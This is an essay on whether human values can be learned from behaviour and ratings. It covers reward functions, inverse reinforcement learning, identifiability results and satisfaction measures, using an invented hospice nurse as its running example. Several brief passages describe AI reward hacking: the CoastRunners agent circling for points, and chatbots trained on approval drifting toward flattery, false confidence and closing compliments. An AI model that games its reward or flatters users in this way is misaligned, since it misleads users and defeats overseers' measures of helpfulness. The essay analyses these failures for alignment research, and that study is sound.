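# Can human values be specified from behaviour, or does it take first-person experience?

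## What it means to specify a person's values

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people want and value. Much of it is engineering to make a system pursue a given aim reliably, but somebody also has to decide what the aim is and put it in a form that a machine can use. Specifying a person's values means doing this for one person, by producing a description, a set of examples or a formula from which a system can work out what that person would stand by, including in situations nobody has asked them about.

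Writing down a person's values fails even for a decision as small as a purchase, as Heylighen (2026) shows in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A shopper weighs price, safety, looks, sustainability, the effort of getting the item home and perhaps some goodwill towards the seller, and the list has no natural end. Nobody can say whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or one and a half times. Most of the standards are also implicit, so the shopper could not list them if asked. Alignment researchers have mostly avoided this problem by having systems learn from people's behaviour, such as what they choose or which of two answers they rate higher. Critics reply that values such as meaning and integrity have a felt side that no list of choices contains. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, and people in the debate use several of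 them loosely.

### The vocabulary

A *value* is something a person considers worth upholding or pursuing for its own sake and uses as a standard when making choices. Someone who values honesty returns the extra twenty when a cashier miscounts the change, and would think less of themselves for keeping it. *AI and My Values* (2026) adopts a similar definition from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as "guiding principles in the life of a person or group" that hold across situations. Some philosophers use the word for facts about what is good, regardless of what anyone thinks. Gabriel (2020) starts from that usage in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, but points out that in practice a system could only follow people's beliefs about value.

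A *preference* ranks one option above another, such as tea over coffee, without giving the reason. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the ranking can express a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement, and that it looks the same in each case. One passenger takes the aisle seat because of a bad knee, another because of a fear of heights. A window seat with extra legroom would satisfy only the passenger with the bad knee. Heylighen defines values as "systematic preferences", meaning the criteria by which someone consistently ranks options. This sense is wider than the one above because it counts a lifelong habit of taking the aisle seat as a value, though hardly anyone pursues that for its own sake.

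Economists deliberately left the felt experience behind people's choices out of their account of preferences because they could not measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto then argued that social scientists should use only rankings, since nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no mention of mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but the practice of inferring preferences from choices passed into machine learning.

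A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and training pushes a system to make the total as large as possible. A video game's scoring rules are a familiar example. Gabriel describes a system that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, where points stood in for racing well. The system went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

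A *behavioural proxy* is an observable act, such as a choice, a click or a rating, that someone uses in place of what a person values. For example, a streaming service might count every series a viewer finishes as one they liked, but it will be wrong about a viewer who fell asleep while the series was playing. A *satisfaction measure* is a score of how pleased someone is with an outcome, such as five stars for a taxi ride. If only the number is used, it is also a behavioural proxy, because you can't tell from the stars whether the passenger liked the driving or the fare.

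*First-person data* is a person's own description of what an experience was like, gathered by a method meant to make it accurate. A patient who rates a headache seven out of ten has given the doctor only a number. The doctor gets first-person data by asking careful, open questions and learning that the pain burns, starts behind one eye and is worst on waking.

Last, a *thick concept* describes and evaluates at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling Jane courageous, which praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. Calling her good praises her but describes almost nothing, so "good" is a thin concept. People mostly use thick words, such as "honest", "cruel" and "dignified", when they talk about what they value. The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term in 1985, probably with "thick description" in mind, the anthropologist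 Clifford Geertz's name for an account of an act that explains what it means in its own culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* warns that a thick description in Geertz's sense need not evaluate anything.

### A nurse after the end of her shift

Two or three times a month, a hospice nurse finishes her shift while a patient with no family in the building is close to death. She clocks out and goes back to sit by the bed, unpaid, sometimes until morning. One day she finds that a patient's two o'clock skin check was never done. The patient is fine, but an inspection is due, and a colleague asks her to fill in the box on the chart. She leaves it blank. When asked, she explains the evenings by talking about what makes the work worth doing, which is a matter of meaning, and her refusal to fill in the chart by saying she could not put her name to it, which is a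 matter of integrity.

The nurse is invented, but her evenings resemble what real nurses report. Tornøe, Danbolt and colleagues (2014), in *The power of consoling presence*, interviewed eight experienced nurses at a Norwegian hospice, who described a shift from doing something for the patient to being with the patient, often in silence. "The only 'tool' you have is yourself," one of them said. A log of completed tasks would have no entry for that hour. Stuart (2026), in *The gift of love*, asked six UK nurses who had cared for dying patients in hospital to build a collage from magazine pictures and talk him through it. One of them, whom he calls Louisa, wants her patients to be loved, and shows it sometimes by holding a hand and sometimes by washing the blood away. She told him "It's the same value," though an observer would see two unrelated tasks.

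Both studies take their method from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view. With eight nurses in one and six in the other, the studies are too small to show how common such experiences are. They do show that a nurse can name a value that connects acts with nothing outwardly in common, which an observer would struggle to infer from the acts alone.

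These terms apply to the invented nurse. Her return to the bedside is a behavioural proxy for whatever she values, and it reveals a preference for staying over going home. She may well rate such a night two out of five on a hospice staff survey, even though she would not have wanted to miss it. "Honest", her word for the blank box, is a thick concept.

Suppose the nurse has a colleague who stays just as often, because he dreads his empty flat, and who also leaves unmade checks blank, because he is afraid of inspectors. For months they produce the same record. Then the hospice buys software that fills gaps in charts with plausible entries no inspector could detect. The colleague is relieved but the nurse finds it intolerable, and the hospice could not have predicted this difference from the record. The software also schedules volunteers to sit with the dying so that staff can go home. She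 might be glad for the patients' sake, or might feel that the hospice had taken something from her, and the hospice could not tell which from the record either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that without knowing the reasons behind a preference, one is unlikely to predict how it carries over to new options in ways the person would endorse.

### Data, goal and understanding

People who say that experience matters for alignment may be making any of three claims, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

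The *data claim* is that knowing what a person values requires evidence about her experience as well as her acts. The *goal claim* is that experience itself is what matters, so serving her well means making her experience go well. The *understanding claim* is that a system must have experience of its own to understand what she values.

The nurse can accept the data claim and reject the other two. She can agree that nobody will learn why she goes back to the bedside without getting her to describe what it is like to be there. This concedes a point about evidence, but not that the experience is what she wants. She wants the patient not to die alone and the chart to be accurate. She would refuse a drug that left her with the feeling of having stayed while the patient died in an empty room. Her own account of the experience shows that her concern is for the patient.

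She also hasn't conceded that whoever acts on her account must feel what she feels. A rota program following instructions based on that account could keep certain evenings free for her and leave blank any check that wasn't made, without feeling anything. A defender of the understanding claim will answer that instructions can't cover every case, and that only a being with feelings of its own would know what to do in the rest. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the data claim and needs its own argument.

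Someone might also accept the goal claim and reject the data claim, holding that pleasure is all that matters and that people's choices track it closely enough. There are alternatives to the goal claim, too. Gabriel distinguishes six things that a system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The goal claim is roughly the view that a system should align with interests, and that a person's interests consist in how her life feels to her. Gabriel notes that some philosophers accept this account of interests, while the most widespread accounts of well-being also include goods such as health, education and social relationships.

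Heylighen rejects the claim that understanding human values takes first-person experience. He argues that language models absorb these values from the statistical patterns of human writing, even though they lack the bodily vulnerability that feeling requires. Ordinary users may agree with him. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system inferred people's values from their conversations and showed them the result. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Their belief supports Heylighen only if people are good judges of whether a machine has understood them.

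The three claims also have different practical consequences. If the data claim is true, developers need interviews, or something like them, as well as logs of people's choices. If the goal claim is true, developers need to change what they train a system to pursue. If the understanding claim is true, a system without feelings could not understand a person's values, however good its data.

### What alignment researchers do by default

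Most alignment research doesn't address these questions because it considers only preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this outlook *preferentism*, the view that preferences adequately represent values and that aligning AI means satisfying those preferences. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes the working assumption as a belief that aligning a machine with preferences aligns it with values.

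Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how widespread it is. They began with four much-cited papers on alignment and collected the 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by number of citations, removed those that used "value alignment" only in passing, and kept 94, a number limited partly by how much a small team could read. Two co-authors read each paper and filled in a rubric of thirteen questions, most of which offered two answers or "not applicable". The first draft of the rubric had no question about whether a paper defines values, because the team assumed that papers on value alignment would. They added one after finding in a first pass that few did.

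| What the annotators recorded | Share of the 94 papers | How often annotators agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Values neither defined nor described | 79% | 75.1% |
| Values treated as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Utility maximisation (people, or the systems that serve them, seek the largest total of one quantity) | 87% | 84.2% |
| Values described thinly | 66% | 52.8% |
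| Values described thickly | 3% | 52.8% |

Most of these researchers did not say what values are, yet nearly all of them treated values as measurable by using preferences. In the usual set-up, a model writes two answers to a prompt and a person or another model picks the better one, so researchers can collect measurements without first asking what they measure. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI. Its annotators had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and the training method then reduced their feedback to a single reward signal. Such a signal does not distinguish a moral conviction from a passing taste, nor would it distinguish the nurse's reason for leaving the box blank from her colleague's. In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, the InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that they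 had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

The figures on thin and thick descriptions deserve little weight because the annotators agreed on that question only about half the time. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70%, and the rate for the thin-or-thick question is among the lowest. The category itself may be part of the problem. Smart and colleagues take "thick" from Geertz and use it to mean a description of values set in a particular society, so a paper about making models honest could count as thin on their rubric even though honesty is a thick concept in Williams's sense.

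The other figures are more reliable, but the sample is biased towards them. All four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or feedback, and researchers who cite such papers will tend to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues concede this about utility maximisation, which they describe as built into the method. They also annotated the papers themselves, and they are critics of the approach they were counting. The papers stop in 2024, so the count misses any later change in practice. It is good evidence about research that trains language models on human comparisons, and weaker evidence about alignment as a whole.

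## Working out values from what people choose

Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice works only for people who choose consistently. Someone who takes tea when she could have had coffee must not, on another day, take coffee when she could have had tea. If her choices pass tests of this kind, an economist can work out how she ranks the options without asking her anything. Economists call the result her *revealed preferences* and often write it as a utility function, which gives each option a number so that she always picks the option with the highest number.

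Real people often fail such tests. Suppose the hospice nurse has a hundred evenings on which she could stay with a dying patient after her shift. She stays on 73 and goes home on 27. By Samuelson's definition, she prefers staying to going home and also going home to staying, so the hospice can't use the definition to work out which she prefers.

### Allowing for noise

Machine learning researchers get round this by assuming that people choose with some randomness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common version, *Boltzmann rationality*:

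P(c) ∝ exp(β·U(c))

P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is the utility the person can expect from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to picking the best option every time. With only two options, the formula depends on the gap between their utilities:

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

If the nurse stays on 73 evenings in 100, β times the gap must be about 1. Her record doesn't determine β or the gap separately.

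| β | Utility of staying minus utility of going home | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She wants to stay and follows her wishes fairly loosely |
| 2 | 0.5 | She wants to stay half as much and follows her wishes more closely |
| −1 | −1 | She wants to go home and tends to do the opposite of what she wants |

If we only want to know which option she prefers, it hardly matters whether β is 1 or 2. But if β is −1, she tends to choose what she likes less, and a helpful system would lock the ward door behind her at the end of each shift.

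Watching her under new conditions may not help. Suppose the hospice starts paying for a taxi home, and she stays on only 62 of the next hundred such evenings, so that β times the gap falls to about 0.5. An observer who assumed β = 1 concludes that the taxi makes going home better by 0.5, while one who assumed β = 2 puts the improvement at 0.25. An observer who assumed β = −1 concludes that the taxi makes going home worse by 0.5, and that she goes home more often because she tends to do the opposite of what she wants. All three interpretations fit both records exactly. Researchers normally exclude the third by allowing only positive values of β, which is a sensible restriction but does not come from the data.

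Economists use the same formula, but they assume that a person always takes the best option and that the observer can't see everything she sees, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. On this reading, she may have had a good reason to go home on those 27 evenings that the observer couldn't see, such as her son having a fever. Some machine learning methods treat the same evenings as mistakes. A system built on the economists' reading would leave her alone on such evenings, while one that treated them as mistakes would remind her to stay.

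Finally, the formula doesn't represent the reason for a choice. The nurse might stay out of love for her patients, out of guilt about a man who once died alone, or because her manager notices who leaves on time. With β at 1, the formula gives a gap of 1 in each case. An observer could distinguish love from fear of the manager if the manager retired, since only the frightened nurse would then start going home on time. But the observer needs the manager to retire, or needs to suspect already that the manager is why she stays.

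### Rewards for sequences and for answers

People mostly act in sequences, where one action sets up the next. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced in 2000, extends the method to these sequences. A researcher lists the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. The researcher also decides how much the person discounts the future, chooses features that might matter to her, such as travel time, and gives each a trial weight.

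A program uses the weights to calculate what a noisily rational person would do, working backwards from later consequences to earlier actions. It then compares how often each feature appears in the predicted and the recorded behaviour, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats until the two match. Rawat and Rust report that an early system of this kind learned from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, without having to ask them for their reasons, and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%.

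Chatbot developers use nearly the same method on comparisons between answers. A *reward model* is a network that gives each answer a score, and developers assume that a rater's choice between two answers follows the two-option formula, with the difference in scores as the gap. They adjust the network to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as a standard economic choice model and points out that pooling many raters' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". If 73 raters in 100 prefer one answer, the fitted gap is 1, whether every rater was wavering or 73 were certain of one answer and 27 of the other.

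### Telling goals from ways of pursuing them

The taxi example illustrates a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about someone's goals from knowing exactly what she would do in every situation. They modelled the person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her reasoning, biases and bad habits. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

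Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward function. So without further assumptions, whatever a system does on the nurse's behalf is at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done, according to some reward function that fits her behaviour.

Scientists usually rule out silly hypotheses by preferring simple ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails here. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No explanation can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself, because applying p to R produces the behaviour. Yet some absurd explanations are barely longer than that program. In one, the nurse has no goals and does everything by reflex. In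 another, her only goal is to do exactly what she does, including forgetting umbrellas, and she never makes a mistake.

A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour will probably be longer, since it has to include the size of each of her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of her social security number, changes how much she will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the explanation would have to include by how much.

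The same behaviour also fits an explanation in which the nurse's goals are the opposite of the sensible ones. If the sensible explanation says she wants R, this one says she wants −R and adds a step to the planner that reverses whatever goals it receives. The program is hardly longer. This is the nurse at β = −1, and watching her in more situations never rules it out, because the two reversals always cancel.

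The mirror-image argument is a proof, as long as the programming language is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones as a conjecture. They can't define "sensible" formally, because such a definition would already solve the problem.

Nobody believes that the nurse longs to abandon her patients and keeps failing. The result matters because her behaviour doesn't rule this out, so something else must. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. They compare their result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". People share enough of these assumptions to agree about one another much of the time, but not always. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians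 gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. One observer might take the nurse's 73 evenings for devotion and another for an inability to leave work at work. Both explanations are believable, and an assistant would treat her quite differently depending on which one it accepted.

### How much more data would help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer doesn't know how the person turns goals into actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave the observer that knowledge, along with unlimited data, and worked out what would still be uncertain. They found that noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. If someone always picks the better option, the observer learns only the order, but if she picks it 73% of the time, the observer also learns how much better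 it is. This works only if the noise follows the formula exactly and the observer knows β.

Some ambiguity remains even so. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour identifies a reward function only up to "a state-dependent potential". An observer can therefore move reward from one stage of an activity to another without changing any prediction. Suppose one reward function gives the nurse a point when a patient dies in company. Another gives her the point when she turns back at the door, and takes it away if she leaves early. Ignoring any discount for delay, the two predict the same behaviour as long as turning back reliably brings her to the bedside. If the hospice transfers the patient to a hospital, the second reward function still predicts that she will turn back, even though the room is empty.

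Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is often harmless when a system uses the reward function in the conditions it was learned in, which helps explain the success with routes. But they warn that if an action's likely results change, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can imply any value for that action.

Some methods narrow the possibilities. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines her rewards up to a constant, if the model of how she chooses is right. They also describe a simulated four-legged ant that learned to walk by imitation and failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A second ant, trained on a reward function recovered from the same kind of demonstrations, developed a crawl. That method's guarantee holds only when the outcome of every action is certain and rewards depend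 on situations, not on actions.

Economists usually fix the value of one option in advance. A study of readers of serialised fiction, for example, set the value of giving up on the story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. For the nurse, zero seems the natural value for going home. It would be wrong for her colleague who dreads his empty flat, but the model would fit his evening choices just as well.

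An error in the assumed model of choice can do even more damage. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be close to the true one. On their scale, where 1 is the greatest possible difference between two reward functions, the error can reach 0.5, which means the inferred and true functions are nearly unrelated. The standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but much research suggests that they don't. These worst-case results show that large errors are possible, not that they are common. An empirical study that Skalse and Abate cite found that wrong models of choice led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

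Recent work tries to improve the models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β between comparisons, where standard methods keep it the same, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less, though somebody still has to decide which judgements those are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people act in a fixed way, and infers rewards from someone who is still learning. For example, a nurse in her first month might go home every evening because it hasn't occurred to her that she could stay.

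### Values that a running total misses

For some values there may be no right reward function to find. The usual kind scores each step by the situation s and the action a, and adds up the scores:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …

Suppose that on Monday the nurse promises a patient she will sit with him on Tuesday. Going home on Tuesday would then break her promise. But if the description of Tuesday evening covers only the patient's condition, the hour and how tired she is, going home gets the same score whether or not she promised. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give promise-keeping and narrative coherence, roughly the way the parts of a life hang together as a story, as examples of what such scoring functions cannot easily express. A researcher can account for the promise by adding "she gave her word" to the description, but must know beforehand that promises matter to the nurse. To account for narrative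 coherence, the researcher would have to put a good part of the nurse's life into the description of every step.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for identifying those tasks. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains one of their counterexamples, in which two ways of behaving differ only in a situation that never comes up. Both collect the same rewards, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Integrity seems to depend partly on what someone would do in situations like that. A nurse who would falsify a chart if asked and one who would refuse get the same total reward if nobody ever asks.

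A utility function over whole histories can express all of this, because it scores a complete sequence of events at once. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a function can fit someone's past choices without predicting her next one. If she buys ten apples and then two oranges, an observer would like to conclude that she prefers apples, but a function that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits just as well.

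### Menus and beliefs

The economist Amartya Sen criticised the consistency test itself. In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), he imagines a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two. She chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, so she fails Samuelson's test, although most people would find her behaviour reasonable. In another example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would leave if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest would learn something about the host from the extra option.

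The noisy-choice model doesn't allow for either case, because the odds of choosing nothing over a given apple depend only on the utilities of those two options, whatever else is in the bowl. The standard reply restores consistency by describing the options more finely, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" become different things. But an observer has to know about politeness already to see that this difference matters and that the colour of the bowl doesn't, and the observer was supposed to learn what matters from the choices.

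A person's choices depend on what she believes, and so do her values. In *The Pointers Problem*, the researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One of the worlds contains a hidden genocide. He ranks that world low only when a picture includes the graves, so the AI concludes that he wants genocides kept out of the news. Wentworth argues that people value things in their model of the world, such as a stranger's happiness, rather than the sights and sounds from which they infer them. A nurse who wants her patient to be at peace can judge this only from his face and breathing, but she would not want a drug that relaxed his face and left him terrified.

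People value some things that their choices cannot affect. Wentworth, for example, cares about the happiness of people he will never meet or affect, so no choice of his could reveal that he cares. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx concludes that an AI must predict most of a person's values from a limited sample of them.

Other things that people value may not exist. Suppose the nurse opens the window after a death so that the soul can leave. A system that shares her beliefs can serve that wish but may get other things wrong, while one that doesn't has to decide what serving it would mean. One reader of Wentworth's post replied that people are used to finding that something they valued isn't real, and that an AI should learn how they would want to deal with it. That seems right, but the AI would then also have to learn how a person revises her beliefs.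 *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about predicting AI systems, formally analyses the same problem, including which actions remain possible when an observer is unsure how the agent believes the world works.

### Preferences as conclusions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties all arise because researchers treat preferences as basic, when people construct them from reasons and values. When the nurse's colleague asked her to fill in the blank box, she saw that an entry would be dishonest, and so she preferred to leave it blank. She didn't look up a stored ranking of the two options. An observer who recorded only her preference would miss the reasoning that led to it.

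A defender of reward functions could answer that honesty can be one of the features the function weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this, but have two objections. First, applying a concept such as helpfulness requires working out what the other person is trying to do and judging whether the action furthered it, which is more than detecting a feature. Second, a single total assumes that people can always trade one value against another at some rate. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where she would risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may rank neither above the other without thinking them equally good, and a utility function cannot represent that.

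This is a strong case against treating preferences as a full description of what someone values. It is a weaker case against learning from choices, because a system could in principle also infer the reasons behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this, but think decisions alone may carry too little information about the concepts people use in making them. They suggest that language models, which learn how people use words like "honest" from large amounts of text, could supply some of the missing information.

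### Does predicting someone settle what she values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reply to Armstrong and Mindermann by assuming *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Acting out of habit, for example, saves the effort of planning when time is short. A system that assumes this will give less weight to an evening when the nurse walks straight to her car after a double shift than to one when she stands in the corridor for ten minutes deciding. The assumption also rules out the nurse at β = −1, since nobody who uses her attention sensibly would reliably do the opposite of what she wants. It is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say researchers need, so the reply is consistent with their result. Resource rationality doesn't distinguish love from guilt or fear, because a tired person can act on any of them.

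Richer formats deal with some of the other problems. Temporal logics can express rules about sequences, such as "if she promises, she later turns up". Reward functions that return several numbers can score honesty and kindness separately until somebody has to weigh them against each other. More kinds of data also help, though Skalse and colleagues found that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same. They expect watching people in several environments to help more.

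Another approach is to predict what people do without looking for a reward function. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a language model from Meta on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices well in some experiments that differed from those in its training data.

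Centaur's success doesn't weaken Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which already assumes an observer who predicts behaviour perfectly. Even a flawless Centaur would supply only p(R), the behaviour itself. Centaur's test was also fairly narrow, since choices in a psychology experiment seldom involve anything a participant would be ashamed to give up.

A better argument for prediction is that behaviour includes what people say. A system that could predict everything the nurse would do could predict how she would react to the taxi, a new manager or software that fills in charts, and what she would answer if a friend asked why she stays. It is hard to see what important fact about her values those predictions would leave out.

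A system that could accurately predict a nurse's behaviour would still need a way to choose between its predictions. Suppose it correctly predicts that she would click "accept" on an automatic chart entry at the end of a twelve-hour shift, and that she would be appalled the next morning that she had. To serve her, the system has to treat one of these responses as her view and the other as a lapse. Greater accuracy would only make both predictions more certain, without showing which response to treat as her view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would favour her judgement the next morning, because they tie people's preferences to what those people would do if they were more thoughtful and better informed. Most people would probably agree, and so would the nurse if asked.

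The obvious remedy is to ask her. Needing to ask her partly supports the data claim, since her choices alone were not enough, but it doesn't yet show that anyone needs to know what her experience is like. "I couldn't put my name to it" is a reason that a colleague could write down without learning anything about how it felt to refuse.

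## Using ratings and satisfaction scores instead of choices

The cheapest way to ask the nurse is to have her give a number. The hospice couldn't tell from her 73 evenings out of 100 whether she wanted to stay, but it could ask after each one how satisfied she was, on a scale from one to five. If she tended to do the opposite of what she wanted, the evenings when she stayed would get low scores. (A rating is also behaviour, so the hospice has to assume that she doesn't rate things backwards too. Few people would object to that.)

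Her score will depend on what the hospice asks and when it asks.

| Measure | A typical question | What the nurse might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating in the moment | How do you feel right now? | Four for most of the night, one during the hour when the patient struggled to breathe |
| Remembered rating | How was that night? | Two |
| Judgement of life as a whole | How satisfied are you with your life? | Four, mostly because of her son |
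| Feeling of purpose | How worthwhile was what you did? | Five |

AI companies mostly collect ratings of the first two kinds. When OpenAI tests a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between two side-by-side answers, and patterns of use, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The list includes no question about the user's life or sense of purpose. A thumbs-up falls somewhere between a rating in the moment and a remembered one, since users give it seconds or minutes after reading an answer, usually before acting on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, knew of no company that trained an advice chatbot on ratings given after users had found out whether the advice was good.

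### When people prefer the longer pain

Ratings given in the moment and ratings given from memory can rank two experiences in opposite orders. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, each student held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters secretly warmed the water by about one degree, which made it less painful but still unpleasant. The experimenters varied which trial came first.

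The students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After a minute the rating was about 8.4 in both trials, and during the extra half-minute of the longer trial it fell by 2.65 on average. The experimenters then let each student choose which of the two trials to repeat as a third. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose it, while the 11 who had felt little or no relief split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the longer trial.

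Kahneman and colleagues explain this by proposing that people judge a past experience by roughly averaging its worst moment and its last moment, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. In an earlier study, people judged someone else's discomfort from scores recorded every five minutes. One series ran 2, 5, 8 and another ran 2, 5, 8, 4. People judged the second to be much less unpleasant, even though it contains more discomfort, totalling 19 against 15. This fits the explanation, because the average of the peak and end is (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for the second series and (8 + 8)/2 = 8 for the first.

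Most of the students wrongly remembered the longer trial as causing less discomfort overall, and their choices closely followed their memories. An economist who inferred their preferences from their choices would have made the same mistake as a researcher who relied on their memories, so agreement between a choice and a later rating is weaker confirmation than it looks. If conversations work the same way, a chatbot trained on ratings given at the end could score better by closing each conversation with a compliment, without giving better advice.

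Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the longer trial a mistake, because they doubt anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. That seems right for cold water but less obvious for a night at the hospice. The nurse may care a great deal about how a patient's last hour went, and may be right to let it outweigh the five hours before it. If we replaced her memory of the night with the sum of her scores in the moment, we would be assuming that every minute matters equally. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and she might well reject it.

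### Choosing what won't make you happiest

People also knowingly choose things that they don't expect to make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave imaginary decisions to 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a national sample reached by telephone, and students at Cornell University. One decision was between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and a job that paid $140,000 and left time for six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied, though some answered only one question. On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time.

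Carelessness does not fully explain the remaining 17%. Among the Cornell students who expected one of the jobs to make them happier, 23% would have taken the better-paid job despite expecting to be happier in the one that allowed more sleep, and only 1% did the reverse. Mismatches were also more common in important decisions. Only 5% of these students chose against their predicted happiness when choosing between an apple and an orange, compared with 38% when choosing between a career they were passionate about and a more practical one. Nearly all of that 38% chose the practical career.

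Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor of what people would choose. After controlling for it, Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status best explained the remaining choices. The wording of the question also mattered. In Denver, answers about life satisfaction matched people's choices better than answers about happiness, with mismatches in 11% of cases.

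The answers were predictions about imaginary cases, and they fit two explanations. Some psychologists think people who choose against their own happiness are making an error, because they give too little weight to how they will feel. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, a later account of this research, raises the possibility that scientists have misread what people want. Benjamin and colleagues don't claim to settle which explanation is right. But the nurse's choice is hard to treat as an error, because she knows the night will be miserable and stays anyway. If the hospice arranged her rota to maximise her satisfaction scores, it would send her home.

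### Training on approval

In these experiments nobody was trying to push the scores up. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was chosen to measure once somebody optimises it. Users probably approve of a chatbot's helpful answers more often than its unhelpful ones, so approval is a reasonable guide to helpfulness before anyone trains on it. But training on approval reinforces anything that wins it, including flattery and false confidence. The more a developer trains this way, the more the highest-scoring answers will include ones that users like but that don't help them.

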